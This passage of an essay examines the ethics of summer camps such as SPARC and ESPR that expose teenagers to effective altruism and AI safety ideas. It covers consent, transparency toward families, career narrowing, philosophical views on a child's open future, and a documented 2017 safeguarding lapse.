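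None of this makes it wrong to teach teenagers, since schools teach impressionable people every day. But instructors should make disagreement easy, particularly when they are impressive and live in the same house as their students.

### Does a hidden purpose defeat consent?

A student can agree to ten days of mathematics and games without agreeing to let anyone try to change her career. The same is true of her parents, who have to consent for her if she is a minor. In the 2020 discussion, a commenter called tamgent thought the question of what parents think was missing, and wrote that parents might have good reason to object if their child changed career plans or gave away pocket money after learning about effective altruism.

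Whether the camps hid anything is partly a factual question, which their public pages help to answer. ESPR (2021) told prospective students that its subjects included AI safety, and named the existential risk researcher Shahar Avin among its past speakers. SPARC's 2024 home page offered students "quantitative skills" and the chance to apply them to the world, but did not mention AI risk or effective altruism. SPARC used almost the same words in 2026. The table compares these descriptions with what organisers and funders wrote for donors, or about grants, at about the same time.

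| Camp | What applicants could read | What donors could read |
|---|---|---|
| ESPR, 2017–2018 | Programming, decision theory, motivation and global health | Directing students to high-impact problems |
| ESPR, 2021–2022 | A broad list that included AI safety | A larger community working on global catastrophic risks |
| SPARC, 2022–2024 | Quantitative skills, from causal modelling to cognitive science | Projects related to effective altruism and longtermism |
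| SPARC, 2026 | The same | AI safety classes, and $120,000 from trading firms |
| ESPR, 2026 | Six sample subjects, including AI, and the main funder's name | Free camps, paid for by a funder of mathematics education |

The camps give applicants and donors mostly the same account of the teaching. They cover a broad range of subjects, and nobody who read ESPR's page in 2021 should have been surprised by a class on AI safety. But they describe the purpose differently, telling applicants about skills and interesting people, and donors about what the students might do afterwards. The gap is widest at SPARC, where the 2026 appeal to donors advertises AI safety classes. The home page mentions neither those classes nor the trading firms.

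In the camps' defence, the documents for donors were public, so a parent who searched for SPARC's name in 2016 could have found Open Philanthropy explaining its hopes about effective altruism and AI risk. The organisers' plans may also have differed from their funder's hopes. Jan Kulveit, ESPR's director, wrote in the 2020 discussion that the camp "is not optimising for" anything like a conversion rate to effective altruism.

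The organisers' own statements are harder to dismiss. MIRI had presented SPARC to its supporters as a search for research talent, and Steinhardt's 2015 grant proposal made AI safety central to the camp's career advice. CFAR, which ran ESPR in 2017, had long called its mission "cause-neutral" but had revised it to focus partly on AI safety, according to *CFAR should explicitly focus on AI safety*, a discussion page on LessWrong. One participant thought the main downside of this focus was the risk to CFAR's brand.

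SPARC could fix most of this with a paragraph on its home page telling applicants that the camp has classes on AI safety, that some of its founders hoped students would work on it, and that trading firms now pay most of the camp's costs. If the organisers feared that this information would put families off, that would show that families needed it.

### Can talk of extinction harm a student?

Buck worried that thinking about AI risk could disorient people, and cited an essay on the subject by Anna Salamon, one of SPARC's founders. He suspected that younger people were more vulnerable. He also worried that the rationality community, the circle around LessWrong and CFAR, could make people feel alienated from society, and thought it sometimes "really mess[es] people up". He didn't have that second worry about effective altruism.

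Nanda's experience was similar. He knew people who had had "pretty negative experiences", and said the problems came much more from the rationality side than from effective altruism, which ESPR did not emphasise strongly. Jessica McCurdy, who had helped run Yale's effective altruism group, thought the risks of teaching only rationality to high school students outweighed the benefits.

Three people sympathetic to the camps thought that teaching reasoning was riskier than teaching about causes. That is awkward for the camps, whose most natural defence is that they mainly teach reasoning and only touch on causes. The reasoning may be riskier because exercises that examine a student's habits, motives and aversions can unsettle many of her beliefs at once, while a lecture on AI mainly affects her views on AI.

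But this evidence is all anecdotal, as is Leaf's report that some of its teenagers felt overwhelmed. Neither SPARC nor FABRIC appears to have published any measure of how students feel in the months after a camp. Such a measure would need a comparison group, since some teenagers who apply to these camps are probably already anxious about AI.

A defender can reply that students will read about extinction anyway, often alone, and that at a camp they can at least talk to researchers who have worried about it for years. ESPR tells parents that its team includes people certified in first aid and crisis intervention. That help is available during the ten-day camp, but a call from staff might be most useful after the student goes home, possibly to a family that finds the whole subject absurd.

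### Does early commitment narrow a life?

Buck gave the example of someone who stops doing mathematics for fun because they feel they must learn about AI safety. He thought people who join very young might miss out on a variety of intellectual interests and end up as worse thinkers. Marisa Jurczyk added that high school students know less about their own skills and tastes, so they could follow standard career recommendations into work they dislike or do badly.

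Jurczyk also gave the best argument for the other side. She kept meeting effective altruists who had studied something of little use to their careers and wished they had heard of the ideas sooner. Many respondents to Open Philanthropy's 2020 survey felt the same, and put the ideal age to first hear of them at about 16. *EA outreach to high school competitors* proposes brief contact with students who enter science, debating and philosophy contests. This would give them more time to think about careers and to build flexible career capital, meaning skills and credentials that remain useful if they change their minds.

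Flexibility is the important part of that proposal. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, pointed out in the 2020 discussion that sensible advice for this age group is already well known: study a quantitative subject, go to a good university and try some projects. This advice keeps a student's options open, but a camp adds little by repeating it. Specific advice is riskier. A 17-year-old who gives up topology in 2026 to master current AI interpretability methods could easily find them obsolete by the time she has a doctorate.

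Buck thought that people who joined the movement earlier changed causes more often, which would suggest that early contact does not fix their views. This is weak evidence, because someone who joined at 16 has had more years to change causes, and moving from global health to AI safety is still a move within effective altruism.

It's also unclear how much the cause gains by reaching people before they are adults. David Moss, who analysed a 2019 survey of effective altruists, compared how engaged people said they were with the age at which they first got involved:

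| Age at first involvement | Engagement compared with others |
|---|---|
| 15–16 | Similar to people who started in their mid-twenties to thirties, but with few respondents |
| 17 | Similar to people who started at 22 or 23 |
| 18–19 | Similar to people who started at 21 |
| 20 | Highest |

The survey missed people who had left, and it measured engagement rather than how much good people did. Still, these figures don't suggest that a movement must reach people at 16 or lose them. ESPR already accepts students up to 19. If it admitted only students 18 or older, the question of recruiting minors would no longer arise. This would mainly hurt students who want the camp's help in choosing a degree, because many of them have to choose at 17.

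### Friends, money and work

A student may meet her closest friends at a camp, return as a counsellor, and later get a grant or a job from someone she met there. Each step is generous, but together they make it harder for her to change her mind. If she decides at 21 that the case for AI risk is wrong, she may fear losing her friends, her references and her next job at once.

The funders wanted the camp's relationship with its students to last. In 2016, Open Philanthropy aimed to pay for more alumni events because it thought these could increase the camp's effect on participants, and it later funded the alumni residency in London. These are ordinary things for an educational charity to offer. A student whose parents can't support her might benefit from them most, but she would also find it hardest to leave the community.

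For many students the friendships are the best part, and gifted teenagers can be lonely. Yan Zhang, SPARC's director, told Davey in 2018 that "different pockets of people interested in different things" were forming social groups, so a former student who loses interest in AI safety can probably keep most of her friends. Neither camp publishes anything that shows whether it would still invite her to events or consider her for the staff.

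### SPARC's defence

Zhang gave the camp's clearest answer to its critics in that interview, telling Davey that SPARC had many conversations about effective altruism, "but we don't push the students to become EA". He thought exposing students to good ideas was a healthier form of mentorship.

The interview appeared on the website of the Future of Life Institute, which had funded SPARC in the hope of producing safety-conscious AI researchers. Zhang's answer is more believable because he had little to gain from that funder by playing down the camp's influence, but it is also what any parent would want to hear. Even if it is true, an instructor who never pushes can still have great influence, and calling the ideas "good" already recommends them.

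A second defence is that bright teenagers can judge arguments for themselves. Ben Pace wrote in the 2020 discussion that he had read the main essays of the rationality movement at about 14 and later attended a CFAR workshop before university. He thought both would have affected him less if he had been older. Some teenagers clearly do look for these ideas, and it would be strange to forbid them to discuss with experts what they already read at home.

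The law treats teenagers as competent to make some decisions but not others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Children's Rights* notes that most jurisdictions do not allow children to vote, marry or buy alcohol. But in England, a 16-year-old can consent to medical treatment. Going to a free summer camp is a smaller decision than having an operation, and easier to undo.

SPARC's own description of its students as unworldly weakens this defence. Zhang listed empathy and social dynamics among the "blind spots" of a mathematically strong teenager. Such a student may quickly find the flaw in a proof but never notice that she accepted a premise because she admired the person who offered it.

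Defenders can also point out that other institutions recruit the young. Olympiad programmes train children for years, churches confirm them, and trading firms pay for camps like SPARC. The British Army takes recruits at 16 with a parent's consent. But a common practice can still be wrong, and these examples support being open about the purpose of recruitment at least as much as they support recruiting minors. Army recruits and their parents know that they are agreeing to military service, and they can refuse.

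### Feinberg's open future

The philosopher Joel Feinberg supplied a test for such cases in "The Child's Right to an Open Future" (1980). Adults have rights that small children cannot yet exercise, such as the right to choose a religion or an occupation. Feinberg argued that these rights are held "in trust" for the child, and that other people can violate them in advance. In his example, someone who cuts off the legs of an infant too young to walk has already violated its later right to walk down the street.

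Bandman (2001), in *A Friendly Critique of a Child's Right to an Open Future*, quotes Feinberg's warning against an education that makes a child "fit for only one way of life". Feinberg was discussing *Wisconsin v. Yoder*, in which the US Supreme Court allowed Amish parents to take their children out of school after the eighth grade. He still accepted the ruling, because he thought missing two years of school was a minor loss for the children but possibly crucial to the survival of the Amish community. Bandman finds this inconsistent, because a teenager who leaves school at 14 may never go back.

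The camps pass this test easily, even in Bandman's stricter version. They take ten days of the summer holidays, so students miss no school. Classes in topology, forecasting and markets give students more options, and they can still choose an unrelated career such as surgery. A camp would fail only if it persuaded students to do something hard to reverse, such as leaving school for the cause.

Feinberg's remarks on influence are less favorable to the camps. He wrote that a neutral state would ideally expose a child to the "largest and most random possible assortment of influences". A house full of instructors who know each other and share many of the same concerns offers a much narrower range. However, Feinberg was writing about the state, and he expected parents to pass on their own values. Camp staff are neither the state nor the parents. Whatever right they have to shape a minor's values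 comes from the parents' permission, so what the parents were told matters a great deal.

In *The Foundation of the Child's Right to an Open Future*, Joseph Millum rejects Feinberg's argument. He distinguishes a strong version of the right, under which a child must reach adulthood with as many options as possible, from a moderate one, which requires only a reasonable range. Under the strong version, a mother who took a good job in another city would violate her son's rights if his new school taught one fewer language, which is absurd. The moderate version is plausible, but Feinberg gives no method for deciding which options belong in the range.

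Millum also rejects the inference from a child's future autonomy to present duties. If you want to borrow someone's pen, you need their permission now, and it doesn't matter that they would have refused yesterday or will refuse tomorrow. Similarly, a child's future right to make a choice does not by itself show that nobody may make it for her today. In a second paper, *No right to an open future*, Millum concludes that there is no distinctive right of this kind, and that the legitimate claims made in its name rest on the child's interests or on other, uncontroversial rights.

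Millum's discussion of preferences is the most useful for judging the camps. He argues that other people can change what an adult wants without violating his autonomy, so they can also change what a child wants without violating the child's future autonomy. Whether they act wrongly depends on their method. You may put someone off whisky by explaining the evidence on alcohol and cancer, but not by hypnotising him without his consent. A car salesman may show that a car suits the buyer's needs, but should not use tricks that trigger an automatic response. Millum adds that older children who can partly decide for themselves deserve some of the same respect now.

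Millum's account fits the students at SPARC and ESPR better than Feinberg's example of an infant does, because they are nearly adults and some are over 18. On this account, an instructor may try to convince a 17-year-old that AI is dangerous, provided he uses evidence and answers her objections. He may not rely on flattery, her wish to belong, or her ignorance of his aims.

### Telling exposure from recruitment

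Even a camp with no cause to promote hopes to change its students. *The ASU summer camp helping teens think critically* (Horne, 2026) describes a week-long philosophy camp for high school students at Arizona State University. The camp's founder, Angela Rodriguez, calls philosophy "a lifestyle" and considers it one of the best things adults can offer the young. Few people would call this recruitment, although she plainly hopes some students will take up philosophy.

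A camp that recruits students and one that only exposes them to ideas could teach the same class on AI risk, so the content of the class can't show which kind of camp it is. The staff's response to a student who listens carefully and decides to study geology is more revealing. If they count her as a failure, they were recruiting, even if they spoke gently. The camp exposed her to an idea if the staff are pleased for her and she gets the same invitations and help as everyone else.

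By this standard, the record is mixed. In 2020, Buck and his readers discussed SPARC's "hit rate" and "conversion rate", which are a recruiter's measures. One reader, Ryan Carey, could not think of anyone from SPARC or EuroSPARC in Britain or the rest of Europe who was working full-time on effective altruism. Another replied that at least a couple of people at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute had attended one of the youth programmes Carey had named. Kulveit thought it was too early to expect many such people, and rejected the measure. The staff of ESPR 2017 had disagreed about whether they wanted effective altruists or curious people.

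SPARC has also done things that a determined recruiter would avoid, such as making classes optional and inviting speakers from finance. So the camps probably expose most students to ideas and recruit a few, sometimes in the same conversation. An instructor may not know which he is doing until he sees how he feels about a student who becomes a geologist instead of working on alignment.

### The 2017 case

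Neither the camps nor any established news outlet appears to have reported staff abusing a student at SPARC, ESPR or PAIR. The one documented case of staff putting students at risk comes from an unusually frank account that CFAR published in 2019 about its dealings with a man it calls Brent.

In September 2018 several people publicly accused Brent of abuse. CFAR considered the allegations credible and came to believe that he had physically, sexually and emotionally abused at least two of his partners. A year earlier, CFAR had allowed him to help at ESPR. Its staff had not heard any abuse allegations then, but many felt that he was sometimes manipulative and often dismissive of ordinary ethical norms. CFAR called it "an obvious error" to ignore this when choosing staff for a youth programme.

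During ESPR, held in the United Kingdom that year, Brent invited a student, a minor, to leave early and join him at Burning Man, a festival in the Nevada desert. He had already persuaded a CFAR employee to ask the camp director to allow it. Several other staff members stepped in to stop the trip, though by then the student had decided not to go. The student does not believe they were harmed. CFAR believes no student was harmed, but called the invitation a clear violation of common-sense ethics.

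CFAR did not invite Brent to any more youth programmes, but it let him attend other events. In January 2018 one of his former partners took allegations of abuse to a panel that CFAR set up to decide who could come to its events. In April the panel advised against banning him, and CFAR's leaders followed its advice. For privacy reasons, the panel had left the allegations out of its report, which CFAR later said read largely "like a pro-Brent press release". CFAR told ESPR's students and their parents about the allegations only once they were public, at least a year after the camp. CFAR does not mention whether anyone told the student's parents about the Burning Man invitation at the time.

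The blogger Defender of the Basic has since defended Brent in *Brent Dill*, calling the story made up and complaining that nobody has checked it. That is an outsider's opinion about the wider allegations, but the account of the invitation comes from the organisation that helped run the camp, which had every reason to wish it untrue.

CFAR blamed itself for spending a lot of time on its curriculum and very little on vetting volunteers and guests, and it adopted policies to make it easier for staff to veto an invitation or raise a concern. The employee who had asked on Brent's behalf left in November 2018, by mutual agreement. CFAR also reported that some of its staff felt Brent had manipulated them, and that his efforts to make them ignore their gut reactions had sometimes worked. If training did not protect adults who taught clear thinking for a living, a class on manipulative rhetoric will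 not protect a 16-year-old, and a camp has to rely on rules that work even when someone has charmed the people in charge.

The case is also relevant to the worry about dependence, because a student who is taught to regard a community as unusually thoughtful and kind may trust everyone in it. Many people told CFAR that they had met Brent at one of its events, or had trusted him more because they saw him there.

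Buck's 2020 post mentioned the danger of abuse in a single line, as something that might arise if more organisations worked with minors in person. Matthew van der Merwe replied that it had already arisen at one of the two camps the post recommended. He called this "a terrible track record" and thought it a strong reason not to expand such work until people could be confident that the organisers had learned from it.

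### Safeguards today

A different organisation has run ESPR since 2019, so CFAR's reforms do not automatically apply there. ESPR collects minors from the airport, and it tells parents that it prioritises staff training and that they can contact the camp with any concerns. It attributes its age limit to the venue's restrictions, so the limit protects younger teenagers only incidentally. SPARC mentions no safeguards on its home page.

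Neither SPARC nor FABRIC appears to have published a child-protection policy or a complaints procedure. They may well have internal ones, but a parent can't read those before sending a child abroad, and a student who needs them may not know they exist.

Other organisations that work with this age group do publish their safeguarding policies. The *Safeguarding Code of Practice* of EYPUK, the British branch of the European Youth Parliament, provides for a designated safeguarding officer and a chain of reporting. It also has sections on sexual and romantic conduct, allegations against the organisation's own representatives, and whistleblowing, as well as a form for reporting incidents. The London School of Economics has published guidance for one of its teams that requires everyone, including temporary workers and volunteers, to report concerns about possible abuse promptly.

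Rules like these would have helped in 2017. Brent was not a permanent employee, so a duty that covered only employees would not have applied to him. The colleague who spoke for him asked the camp director for permission, which implied that a director could approve a private trip with a student. A written ban would have ended the conversation, and a safeguarding officer would have had to record it.

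FABRIC could publish its rules on relationships between students, and between students and staff, and the name of someone outside the camp to whom students can complain. The need for this is greatest at PAIR, where people aged 16 to 21 share a country house with the staff for ten nights.
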